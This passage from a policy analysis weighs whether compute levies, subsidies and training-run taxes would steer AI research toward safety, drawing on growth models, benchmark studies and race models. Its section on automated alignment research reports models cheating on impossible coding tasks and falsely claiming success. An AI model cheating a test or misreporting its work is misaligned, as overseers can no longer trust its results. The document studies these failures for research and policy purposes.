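### How much one field learns from the other

The general theory of directed technical change allows for the spillovers that the 2012 model leaves out. Acemoglu (2001), in *Directed Technical Change*, developed the framework behind the climate model, and his lecture notes, *14.452 Economic Growth* (2024), give a research equation with a parameter δ. It measures state dependence, which is how much a field's own past work, rather than the other field's, makes its research productive. With K for the stock of capability knowledge, S for the stock of safety knowledge and R for the number of researchers in each field, the equation becomes:

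New capability knowledge = η_K × K^((1+δ)/2) × S^((1−δ)/2) × R_K

New safety knowledge = η_S × S^((1+δ)/2) × K^((1−δ)/2) × R_S

The η terms measure how easy each field is to advance. If they are equal, dividing the first line by the second shows that one capability researcher produces (K/S)^δ times as much new knowledge as one safety researcher. With a capability lead of 10, this ratio is 10 at δ = 1 (the climate model's assumption), about 2 at δ = 0.3, and 1 at δ = 0, where each field draws equally on both stocks.

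With this research equation added to the 2012 model, the relative profit of safety research becomes

Relative profit ≈ (S/K)^((1−α)(ε−1) − (1−δ))

With α at one third, lock-in requires ε above 1 when δ is 1 and above about 2.05 when δ is 0.3. At δ = 0 the threshold is 2.5, as in the earlier example of equal spillovers. Lock-in is even rarer in Acemoglu's lecture notes, because workers there cannot change sectors. With the same α, it requires ε above 4.5 at δ = 0.3 and never happens at δ = 0. A laboratory can move its chips between uses, so the version with mobile workers is probably closer to AI.

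Acemoglu notes that δ is hard to measure, and no one appears to have estimated it for capability and safety research. A single value of δ also implies that each field learns equally from the other. Learning may be more lopsided in AI than in energy, because a capable model can itself do safety research, while safety research may contribute less to capability.

Suppose that a 1 percent rise in capability knowledge makes a safety researcher 0.7 percent more productive, and that safety knowledge does not help capability research. A capability lead of 10 still makes a capability researcher about twice as productive as a safety researcher, as in the symmetrical case with δ at 0.3, but the dependence now runs only one way. If capability knowledge doubles, a safety researcher becomes 1.62 times as productive and a capability researcher twice as productive, so safety research improves but falls further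 behind.

Because safety research depends on capability knowledge, a levy can slow it even if the levy exempts safety compute. If the levy leaves capability knowledge 10 percent lower than it would have been, each safety researcher achieves about 7 percent less.

### Whether capability already brings safety

Capability research might also make models safer without any involvement from safety researchers. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for signs of this in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score by combining its results on twelve capability tests. They then checked whether models with higher scores also ranked higher on tests used as evidence of safety or alignment.

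Scores on many safety benchmarks were correlated with general capability. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations by how well people would like them, the rank correlation with capability was 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, it was 0.62. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues warned that a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety, which they called safetywashing.

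A high correlation could mean that more capable models really are safer in the way the test measures, or that the test mostly measures capability. In either case, a rule requiring a high score on such a test would redirect little research, since a developer could pass by improving capability as usual.

Later work found no general rule for how safety scores relate to capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One test, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe. When the researchers gave equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records, the scores correlated at 0.71 with scores on a general-knowledge test. When they counted only how often a model recognised safe records, the correlation fell to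 0.16. The models and records were the same, so the correlation with capability depended on the scoring method.

More knowledgeable models did worse on a different measure, how often they avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 across 21 models, but it weakened when Wang and colleagues added more models. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety tests had also disappeared when they went from seven models to 18, so results from small groups of models deserve caution.

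The audit also shows how a deployment rule could fail. A program that labels every record unsafe scores 0.69 on R-Judge's headline measure. That is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A developer required to reach a certain score could do so without making its model better at recognising danger.

Reviews of the wider literature are also mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some safety properties improve as models grow, some worsen, and many stay flat or vary with the method. Most of the studies it draws on compare only two to five model sizes or mix unrelated model families. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes preliminary evidence from several tests that more capable agents are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their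 own. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) finds that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general capability gains would predict. Capability research therefore provides some kinds of safety, but not enough to replace dedicated safety research.

### Using capable models for safety research

The strongest evidence that capability helps safety research comes from AI agents that do the research themselves. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether models, which already help to develop their successors, can help alignment researchers as much. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested this on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with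 something harmful).

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared the score with the others before trying again. A separate monitoring program rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model or used the test data. The researchers also discarded methods that clearly weakened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

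The agents reduced all ten faults. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. About three quarters of the methods used the small model's own output as training data. The agents were not allowed to copy from stronger models, so the gains had to come from the methods they found.

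Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while the average human proposal closed 20 percent. However, Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20 percent.

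An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training, while eight hours of one person's work would cost $1,200. At these prices, a laboratory could do far more safety research of this kind for the same money, but nearly all of the cost would be compute. A uniform levy would therefore fall more heavily on automated safety research than on the human work it replaces.

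In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65 percent of the gap on a simulated safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This suggests that safety research does not always need a model more capable than the one under study. But the two models were close in general capability, scoring 156 and 158 on an Epoch AI index, so the result is weak evidence about models that differ more.

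### Where automated research may favour capability

All ten faults had good tests, and the agents could try many ideas quickly. Capability research has these advantages more often than safety research does. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers can usually measure capability directly, improve the model and measure it again. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they cannot safely give it that chance, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how much it proves.

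Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect automation to make some of these judgements worse. Training an agent to produce research that people approve of removes only the mistakes people notice. Agents built on the same model may also repeat the same error, so several studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one. Bowkis and colleagues cite early signs of unreliable work from tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples.

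Chen and colleagues found less cheating under supervision, in 2.4 percent of attempts (39 of 1,601). Most of these agents had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. The researchers still warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and their tests do not cover faults that are rare or still unknown. They also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

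Greater capability therefore seems to help safety research a lot with faults that researchers can already measure, but only a little with the hardest questions about advanced models. On those questions, more research could even do harm if it makes people confident in an unsafe model. A levy that exempted automated safety research without improving how its results are checked could lead to many more studies without adding much reliable knowledge.

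### When safety research advances capability

Knowledge may also flow from safety research to capability research. Ren and colleagues describe the argument that training a model to satisfy people's preferences makes it more capable, since people prefer intelligent assistants. In that case, a laboratory could move compute to alignment and still improve its product. Gan also notes this overlap.

Ren and colleagues' correlations cannot prove that alignment work raised capability, because they compare finished models and do not show which research caused the improvement. Chen and colleagues tested whether a safety method had made a model significantly less capable, but not whether it had made the model more capable, so their experiment does not settle the question either.

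Safety research can be worthwhile even if it also advances capability. Suppose an hour of safety research produces one unit of safety knowledge and 0.3 units of capability knowledge, while an hour of capability research produces one unit of capability knowledge and 0.3 units of safety knowledge. Moving an hour from capability to safety then adds 0.7 units of safety knowledge and removes 0.7 units of capability knowledge. The spillovers make redirection less effective, but it is useless only if both kinds of research produce the same mixture. A regulator should therefore favour safety work that adds little to capability. For the same reason, Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

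Safety research can also bring dangerous models to market sooner without making them more capable. In the deployment rule example, shifting effort to safety moved the release from month 15 to month 10.5. That is acceptable if 150 units of safety knowledge are enough, but if the regulator has set the requirement too low, the extra safety research shortens the time to discover the mistake.

### The predicted direction in each case

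Ordinary reliability mostly complements capability, and capable models already help with it, so it should attract research without a tax. Preventing catastrophes is closer to a public good, and much of that work involves the judgements that are hardest to automate. A tax alone would affect this research least, although the case for public support is strongest there.

The table applies the profit formula to a hypothetical capability lead of 10, with α at one third. It sets ε at 3 for substitutes and 0.5 for complements, and δ at 1 for weak spillovers and 0.3 for strong ones. The tax is a charge on using capable models and corresponds to the climate model's tax on dirty energy.

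| Role of safety | Spillovers | Profit of safety research relative to capability research | Direction without a policy | Effect of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Weak | 5% | Capability | Redirects research for good if it starts at 178% or more |
| Substitute | Strong | 23% | Capability | Redirects research for good if it starts at about 63% or more |
| Complement | Weak | 2.2 times | Safety until it catches up, then both | Speeds up the change slightly, with no lasting effect |
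| Complement | Strong | 10.8 times | The same, with a stronger pull towards safety | The same |
| Public good | Weak | None | Capability | Does not redirect research |
| Public good | Strong | None | Capability, though it makes any funded safety work more productive | Does not redirect research, and makes funded safety work less productive if it slows capability |

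## Separating a change of direction from a loss of speed

The tax in the climate model falls on a product and redirects research because customers buy less of that product. A levy on research compute raises the cost of research directly, whether or not customers react. It favours safety only if it raises the cost of capability research by a larger factor than the cost of safety research. If it raises both by the same factor, research slows without changing direction.

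### How a levy changes the cost of research

Suppose that research needs compute and labour, and that a laboratory always spends a fixed fraction κ of a project's cost on compute, whatever the prices. The cost of a project is then proportional to

(price of compute)^κ × (wage)^(1−κ)

A levy at rate t multiplies the price of compute by (1+t), so it multiplies the cost of the project by (1+t)^κ. With κ at 0.7, a levy of 50 percent raises the cost by 33 percent. The increase would be 35 percent if the laboratory kept the same mix of chips and people, but it saves a little by using fewer chips and more people.

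Let κ_K be the compute cost share of capability research and κ_S that of safety research. The cost of capability research relative to safety research changes by these factors:

Targeted levy: (1+t)^κ_K

Uniform levy: (1+t)^(κ_K − κ_S)

These formulas come from textbook cost theory, not from a published model of AI. The table applies them to invented shares of 0.7 for capability and 0.4 for safety.

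| | Targeted levy | Uniform levy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of capability research, 50 percent levy | +33% | +33% |
| Cost of safety research, 50 percent levy | unchanged | +18% |
| Cost of capability relative to safety, 50 percent levy | +33% | +13% |
| Levy needed for a boost of about 2.5 times | about 270% | about 2,080% |

The boost of 2.5 times comes from the climate example with a dirty lead of 2. The required levies are so high because a levy on research compute, like the research subsidy in that example, does not become more effective when customers switch easily, the way a product tax does.

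A uniform levy favours safety only if safety research is less compute-intensive than capability research. If safety research had a compute share of 0.9 and capability research stayed at 0.7, a 50 percent levy would make capability research 8 percent cheaper relative to safety research. Safety's share could rise that high if AI agents took over much of safety researchers' work, as in the Claude experiments, where nearly all of the cost was compute.

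### From relative cost to the amount of safety research

A change in relative cost does not necessarily redirect research toward safety. The invented laboratory from the first section does 90 units of capability research and 10 of safety research a month. Suppose each unit initially costs the same, the total budget is fixed, the compute shares are those given above, and a 50 percent levy on compute takes effect. The outcome depends on how much the laboratory changes the ratio of safety to capability research when their relative cost changes by 1 percent.

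| Change in the research ratio for a 1 percent change in relative cost | Targeted levy: capability | Targeted levy: safety | Uniform levy: capability | Uniform levy: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 68.7 | 8.8 | 68.2 | 8.0 |
| 1 percent | 67.8 | 10.0 | 67.8 | 8.5 |
| 2 percent | 65.6 | 12.9 | 66.9 | 9.5 |
| 3 percent | 63.0 | 16.4 | 65.9 | 10.5 |

A targeted levy increases safety research only if the response is above 1 percent. Below that, the laboratory values the two kinds of research mainly in combination, so it spends more of its budget on the taxed kind to limit the loss, and safety research shrinks. This case is a serious possibility because much of today's safety work complements capability research.

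A uniform levy also raises the cost of safety research, so with these shares it increases safety research only if the response exceeds about 2.5 percent. In the 2 percent row, safety research falls from 10 to 9.5 units, even though its share of the work rises from 10 to 12.4 percent.

The laboratory still gains time in every row. With a response of 1 percent, the uniform levy delays the dangerous ability in the earlier example from month 10 to about month 13. By then the laboratory has 113 units of safety knowledge instead of 100. Under the targeted levy, it has 133.

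### What is known about the cost shares

The best available estimate of compute's share in capability research is about a third. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses an earlier estimate that labour has a weight of about 0.67 in OpenAI's research on better algorithms, which leaves 0.33 for compute. At that share, a targeted levy of 50 percent raises the cost of capability research by only 14 percent, and a boost of 2.5 times would take a levy of over 1,500 percent. But the estimate leaves out the final training of large models, which is mostly a compute expense, so compute's share of all capability work should be higher.

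No comparable estimate seems to exist for safety research. Compute's share of costs probably varies a lot between safety projects. A researcher who writes a threat analysis needs hardly any compute, while a team that trains hundreds of small models to test a method needs a great deal. A uniform levy favors whichever kind of research spends a smaller share of its budget on compute, so it is uncertain whether the levy would shift research toward safety or away from it.

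The assumption of constant shares may also be wrong. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) make it in their model in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, but note that the best investment plan might include more scientists if compute replaces them less easily than the assumption implies. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily compute and scientists replace each other. They compared research compute per employee with the price of compute relative to wages, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

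The two versions gave opposite answers. In the simpler one, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of compute reduces compute per employee by 2.58 percent, so researchers can replace chips quite easily. The other version assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Its estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that people cannot replace experiments at all.

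Both estimates are uncertain, because Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations from four firms and assumed that every firm's research compute was a third of its training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Still, the estimates give a useful range for the effect of a levy. The next table applies them to the invented shares of 0.7 and 0.4.

| How easily labour replaces compute | Targeted levy of 50% | Uniform levy of 50% | Largest shift from any targeted levy | Largest shift from any uniform levy |
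|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (0) | +35% | +12.5% | no limit | 1.75 times |
| Constant cost shares (1) | +33% | +13% | no limit | no limit |
| Easily (2.58) | +29% | +13% | 2.14 times | 1.55 times |

The three assumptions give nearly the same results for a levy of 50 percent, but very different results for very high levies. If labour replaces compute easily, a laboratory can avoid most of the levy by hiring people, and even a targeted levy cannot produce a 2.5-fold boost. A uniform levy cannot produce that boost under either of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, so the figure of 2,080 percent depends entirely on the assumption of constant shares.

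If AI agents did most of the research in both fields, labour would become a compute cost, and compute's share of research costs would approach 1 in each field. A targeted levy would then raise the cost of the research it targets by nearly the full rate of the levy. A uniform levy would raise costs in both fields by nearly the same factor, so it would have almost no effect on the direction of research.

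### A race between developers

Cost formulas ignore competition, although a laboratory's choice between safety and speed depends partly on what its rivals do. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied the price of compute in a race between developers. Each developer buys compute at a price r and divides it between safety (X_s) and performance (X_p), with these results:

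Performance = B × X_p^β

Safety = A × X_s^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β describe how fast safety and performance grow with compute. This α is not the α in the climate model, which is the weight of machines. The key parameter, θ, is about the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 percent and safety compute stays the same.

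A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance of all developers. Safety is measured in odds, so a value of 9 means a 90 percent chance of not causing a disaster. In the main version, every developer can cause one, and the chance of escaping disaster is the product of the developers' separate chances. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and every developer loses an amount d. Each developer therefore maximises

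(chance of no disaster × chance of winning) − (chance of disaster × d) − r × (X_s + X_p)

Jensen and colleagues find that, with identical developers, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. They could not solve the model in general, so they computed the outcome for many combinations of parameters and checked that the rule held in each.

When α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. Doubling performance then takes four times as much performance compute. To keep the more capable system equally safe, safety compute has to double if θ is 0.5, quadruple if θ is 1, and grow eightfold if θ is 1.5. Making compute more expensive therefore helps only if the compute needed for safety grows faster than the compute needed for performance.

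Under a 50 percent levy, developers who spend the same amount of money as before can buy two thirds as much compute. Suppose they cut safety and capabilities compute by a third each. With θ at 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster fall by 10 percent, because the loss of safety compute outweighs the benefit of weaker systems being easier to make safe. With θ at 1.5, that benefit is greater than the loss, and the odds rise by 11 percent.

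### Whether the levy changes the split of compute

Developers can also respond by dividing their compute differently. The model's equations give the new split for two identical developers. The table assumes that each developer loses the equivalent of half the prize's value if a disaster occurs, and that each starts with a 10 percent chance of causing one. Jensen and colleagues consider only one price for all compute, so the rows for a levy on performance compute extend their model.

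| θ | Policy | Safety compute (start = 100) | Performance compute (start = 100) | Safety's share of compute | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No levy | 100 | 100 | 33% | 81.0% |
| 0.5 | 50% on all compute | 70 | 65 | 35% | 79.8% |
| 0.5 | 50% on performance compute | 95 | 69 | 41% | 82.1% |
| 1.5 | No levy | 100 | 100 | 50% | 81.0% |
| 1.5 | 50% on all compute | 65 | 71 | 48% | 81.7% |
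| 1.5 | 50% on performance compute | 91 | 79 | 53% | 83.0% |

The levy on all compute changes the split by only about two percentage points, and when θ is 1.5 the change is away from safety. Developers still spend almost the same amount of money, because the prize they compete for has not changed, so they buy about a third less compute and both kinds of research shrink. Where the levy reduces the risk, it does so by making systems less capable.

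The share of compute that goes to safety moves in the opposite direction to the level of safety. As a disaster becomes less likely, another unit of safety compute prevents less harm, so developers put a larger share into winning. When θ equals α/β, the price of compute affects neither the split nor the level of safety.

Taxing performance compute alone works better but still does not redirect compute toward safety. The safety share clearly rises in both cases, but safety compute falls by 5 to 9 percent because developers build weaker systems, which need less safety work, and save some of the money. If θ were zero, so that performance had no effect on safety, safety compute would not change.

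These results come from a model with one decision, one prize and one input. Because compute is the only cost, κ is 1 in both fields, so a uniform levy cannot change their relative cost. A model that included labour would leave more room for redirection, though not necessarily towards safety.

There is little evidence about θ. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment by Anthropic researchers in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, which would suggest that cheap compute doesn't harm safety. They also note that θ could be negative for products such as self-driving cars, which customers buy only if they are safe. Neither observation establishes the value of θ for preventing catastrophes, where customers exert much less pressure for safety.

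### Cheaper compute for one developer

If a government can set a different price for each developer, it can also use subsidies, whose effect depends heavily on their size. Jensen and colleagues find that very cheap compute for a single developer can bring the chance of a safe outcome arbitrarily close to 1, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy leaves the race close and lets the developer buy more performance, so risk rises at first unless θ is low.

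The result for large subsidies holds only if developers value performance only as a means of winning. A developer that also earned more from a more capable system would have a reason to keep improving it after its rivals dropped out. A government would also have to accept a near-monopoly.

When a moderate subsidy halves one developer's price, the best recipient depends on θ and on which developers can cause a disaster. Suppose one developer is twice as productive at improving performance, and every developer can cause a disaster. If θ is high, subsidizing the stronger developer is better than subsidizing the weaker one, because a larger lead reduces the pressure to neglect safety. If θ is low, subsidizing the stronger developer makes the outcome worse, because the weaker one neglects safety to stay competitive. At the highest plotted values of θ, giving no subsidy was best.

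Helping the more cautious developer is not reliably better either. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it helps to support a developer that thinks safety is difficult against one that thinks it is very easy. When their beliefs are closer, the support can backfire by pushing the careless rival to take more risks. When developers differ in how much they would lose in a disaster, Jensen and colleagues often find it better to subsidise the one that would lose less.

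Jensen's own summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. It suggests making the price depend on conduct, for example by giving a discount to developers that pass a safety audit. The paper also cites a 2021 model by Han and colleagues in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development both reduce risk under some conditions, but only the taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation.

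### Later models of the race

Taking resources away from developers can even make a race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across most mental work. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make a catastrophe on AGI's arrival more or less likely, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value.

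Below the critical number of firms, each firm expects to gain from reaching AGI. Above it, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a rival's catastrophe would hit them anyway. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can fund more safety work alongside its capability work. A compute levy on a concentrated industry would take those resources away. The frontier has a handful of developers, but nobody has measured the critical number, so the model gives a reason for caution about levies but doesn't predict their effect.

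*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a clearer example of a rule that increases safety research without slowing capability progress. In its model, three laboratories compete for commercial leadership. Each starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and the rest serving customers. When a rule raises the safety share to 25 percent, the laboratories move all the compute that served customers into research, which also raises the capability share to 75 percent. By Gan's formula, they then reach the final level of capability in about 16 months instead of 18.

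Risk still falls in that scenario, from 75 to 53.6 percent. It would be 4.1 percent with the same safety share and a common limit on capability research, set at the level that best serves the laboratories' joint interest. The starting risk is an assumption borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The race model also leaves out income from serving customers, so laboratories in it abandon that work too easily. But the model shows why safety research can increase without capability research slowing down.

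In Gan's earlier model, which has a single regulated laboratory, compute for safety can come from customers without delaying any new capability. Spending that compute early cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also slows capability research. In this model, redirection alone gives nearly all the benefit when the permitted loss to customers is moderate. Once research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, a level that Anthropic may already have passed, taking compute from capability research causes a smaller loss than taking it from customers.

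Some race models cannot represent a redirection of research toward safety, because developers' choices do not affect safety knowledge. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose only how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Once the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits.

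If the risk of a disaster is low, the firms always race. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. If the risk is high, only pacing is stable. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, although racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Development has no direct cost in the model, so the model cannot show how a levy would shift the boundaries between these levels of risk. It suggests that a levy might be unnecessary where firms fear a disaster enough, and that hidden progress inside the firms would undermine their restraint.

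Other models concern the timing of release. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats safety work as a burden on computing power and time, which developers minimise because they fear coming second. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead firms to release too early, but can also lead them to release too late because they wait to learn from their rivals' experience. A levy that delays release would help with the first problem but worsen the second.

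### How much a loss of compute slows progress

A uniform levy does not look like a dependable way to redirect research in any of these models, so much of its value would have to come from slowing capability progress. Whitfill and colleagues estimate how strongly that progress depends on compute. They measure progress by the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. The evaluation organisation METR found that this horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

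In their model, more training compute improves an AI system directly, and more compute for experiments leads to better algorithms, which make all later training more effective. Since compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single relationship between compute and time horizon explained about 91 percent of the variation within the families, though time horizons levelled off somewhat among the largest models. When human researchers are added to the theory, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

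OpenAI projects that the growth of compute will slow after about 2028. Under that projection, the model predicts that AI would complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and that 80 percent reliability would be delayed by seven years. These dates are already doubtful, because METR's later measurements show task length doubling faster than every seven months, but the relationship between growth in compute and growth in task length could still hold.

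A levy at a constant rate reduces the amount of compute once, after which compute grows at the same rate as before. If spending is fixed and compute doubles every six months, a 50 percent levy delays reaching any given level of compute by about three and a half months, the time compute takes to grow by half. For compute to double every 12 months instead, the levy would have to rise to 100 percent after one year, 300 percent after two and 700 percent after three.

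Gan's race model gives a slightly shorter delay, because more capable models speed up research and the pace depends on the square root of research compute, a relationship Gan assumes rather than estimates. Cutting research compute by a third lowers the pace by 18 percent at any given level of capability, so research that would have taken 18 months takes 20.3. Halving research compute extends this to only 22.1 months, because the laboratory's total compute keeps growing in the meantime.

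Much deeper cuts in compute slow progress more. In 2026 simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI will automate its own development, median progress was about six times slower with a tenth of current compute than with compute frozen at its current level. The 80 percent range was 3.5 to 8 times slower. The pace first fell tenfold, because experiments, automated researchers and training all lost nine tenths of their compute, then partly recovered as better software made each remaining chip more useful.

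If the same relationship held for smaller cuts, losing a third of all research compute would lower the pace by about 27 percent, with a range of 20 to 31 percent. The estimate rests partly on a survey of AI researchers about how much their work depends on experiments. It also assumes that developers never have to restart training from scratch. A cut would be more damaging if they did.

All of these estimates would overstate the slowdown if AI researchers could make rapid progress without many large experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that this possibility, like the cost of the levy, depends on how easily intelligence can replace experiments, which is uncertain. If their higher estimate is right, better software could produce better AI researchers, who in turn improve the software, with no growth in compute. If experiments are indispensable, as their other estimate implies, compute remains the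 bottleneck and a levy would still slow research.

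## Choosing what to tax

The targeted levy in the previous section assumed that a tax office knows which chips are used for capability research. In practice, a levy has to start from something officials can count. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) sets out what makes a good tax base, the thing a tax is charged on. Officials must be able to verify it from records, and it must fit the purpose of the tax. If the purpose is to change behaviour, the base should be close to the harm and must be something the taxpayer can reduce.

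The five bases below differ mainly in which of a laboratory's three uses of compute they make more expensive.

| Tax base | Who pays first | What officials can count | Use that becomes dearer | Likely push on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buyers or importers | Chips sold | All three | Slower, direction uncertain |
| Data centres and their electricity | Operators | Receipts, electricity | All three | Slower, with more work on efficiency |
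| Training runs above a threshold | Developers | Calculations in each large run | Mostly capability research | From large runs to small experiments |
| Tokens sold | Developers, then customers | Billed tokens | Serving customers | None at first, or slightly more research of both kinds |
| Capability research | Developers | Little beyond the developers' own labels | Capability research | Towards safety, if the labels are right |

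### Chips and data centres

A chip tax is the simplest to collect because few companies make advanced chips. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a survey from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists both a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. But nobody at the point of sale knows how a chip will be used, so the tax works as a uniform levy, and its effect on the direction of research is just as uncertain. It also doesn't apply to chips that laboratories already own, which gives those with large stocks an advantage over newcomers.

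Data-centre taxes have attracted the most political interest. Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* that Senator Warren called in May 2026 for an excise tax (a charge on a particular product or activity) on the energy data centres use. Utilities already meter electricity, so the amount used is easy to verify, but Faivre and Cen note that it is hard to separate AI from other computing.

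A tax on chips or electricity raises the price of compute by less than the tax rate. In an invented example, an hour of chip time costs $1, of which 60 cents pays for the chip, 10 cents for electricity and 30 cents for everything else. A 50 percent tax on chips then raises the cost of compute by 30 percent, but a 50 percent tax on electricity raises it by only 5 percent. The electricity tax would have to be 500 percent to match the 50 percent compute levy in the earlier examples.

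Faivre and Cen expect an electricity tax to encourage more efficient ways of training and running models. That would be good for the power grid, but work that makes the same abilities cheaper counts as capability research. Any tax on compute raises the reward for finding algorithms that need less of it, so Hicks's idea works against redirection here. The cost formulas in the previous section leave this effect out, so they probably make a tax look somewhat better for safety than it would be.

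If data centres' receipts were taxed, a laboratory that rents its compute would pay through a higher rent. A company that runs its own models in its own data centres receives no rent for this use, so the law would have to assign a price to it. Otherwise the tax would favour companies such as Google and Meta over laboratories that rent.

### Large training runs

Governments have already used the number of calculations in a training run as a rough measure of a model's capability and risk, as in the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order (Irwin, Wu and Barez, *Position*, 2026). A levy could use this measure to charge only for runs above a certain size, though none of Ramzanali's 34 taxes does so.

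A tax on large training runs comes closest to redirecting research toward safety, among the taxes whose base officials could realistically measure. Much safety research uses small models, as Anthropic's automated researchers did. The tax would exempt that work and fall on the runs that produce the most capable models. But it would also exempt the small experiments in which capability researchers look for better algorithms, and it would charge a laboratory for retraining a very large model to make it safer.

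How the threshold works matters as much as the rate. Suppose the threshold is 100 units of compute and the rate is 50 percent. If the tax covers the whole of any run that passes the threshold, a laboratory owes the price of 50.5 units for a run of 101 units and nothing for a run of 99. Many laboratories would stop at 99 and spend the difference on experiments. If the tax covers only the excess, a laboratory owes the price of half a unit for the run of 101 and has little reason to stop just short of the threshold.

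Better algorithms also make a fixed threshold less effective. Irwin and colleagues describe a developer that halves the calculations needed to produce the same output and so halves its bill under a tax on calculations. They worry that the tax would no longer reflect how much human work AI replaces. A safety levy would have the same problem, because a training run below the threshold can produce a model as dangerous as an older one trained above it.

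A levy on all training, however small, would have other drawbacks. Faivre and Cen warn that it could lead companies to use models off the shelf rather than adapt them to their own setting, and some of that adaptation makes products safer.

### Tokens sold to customers

In May 2026, Representative Greg Casar proposed taxing tokens, the small pieces of text, often parts of words, by which laboratories bill many customers. According to Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*, he argued that revenue would rise along with AI use and layoffs, even if AI companies had not yet made a profit.

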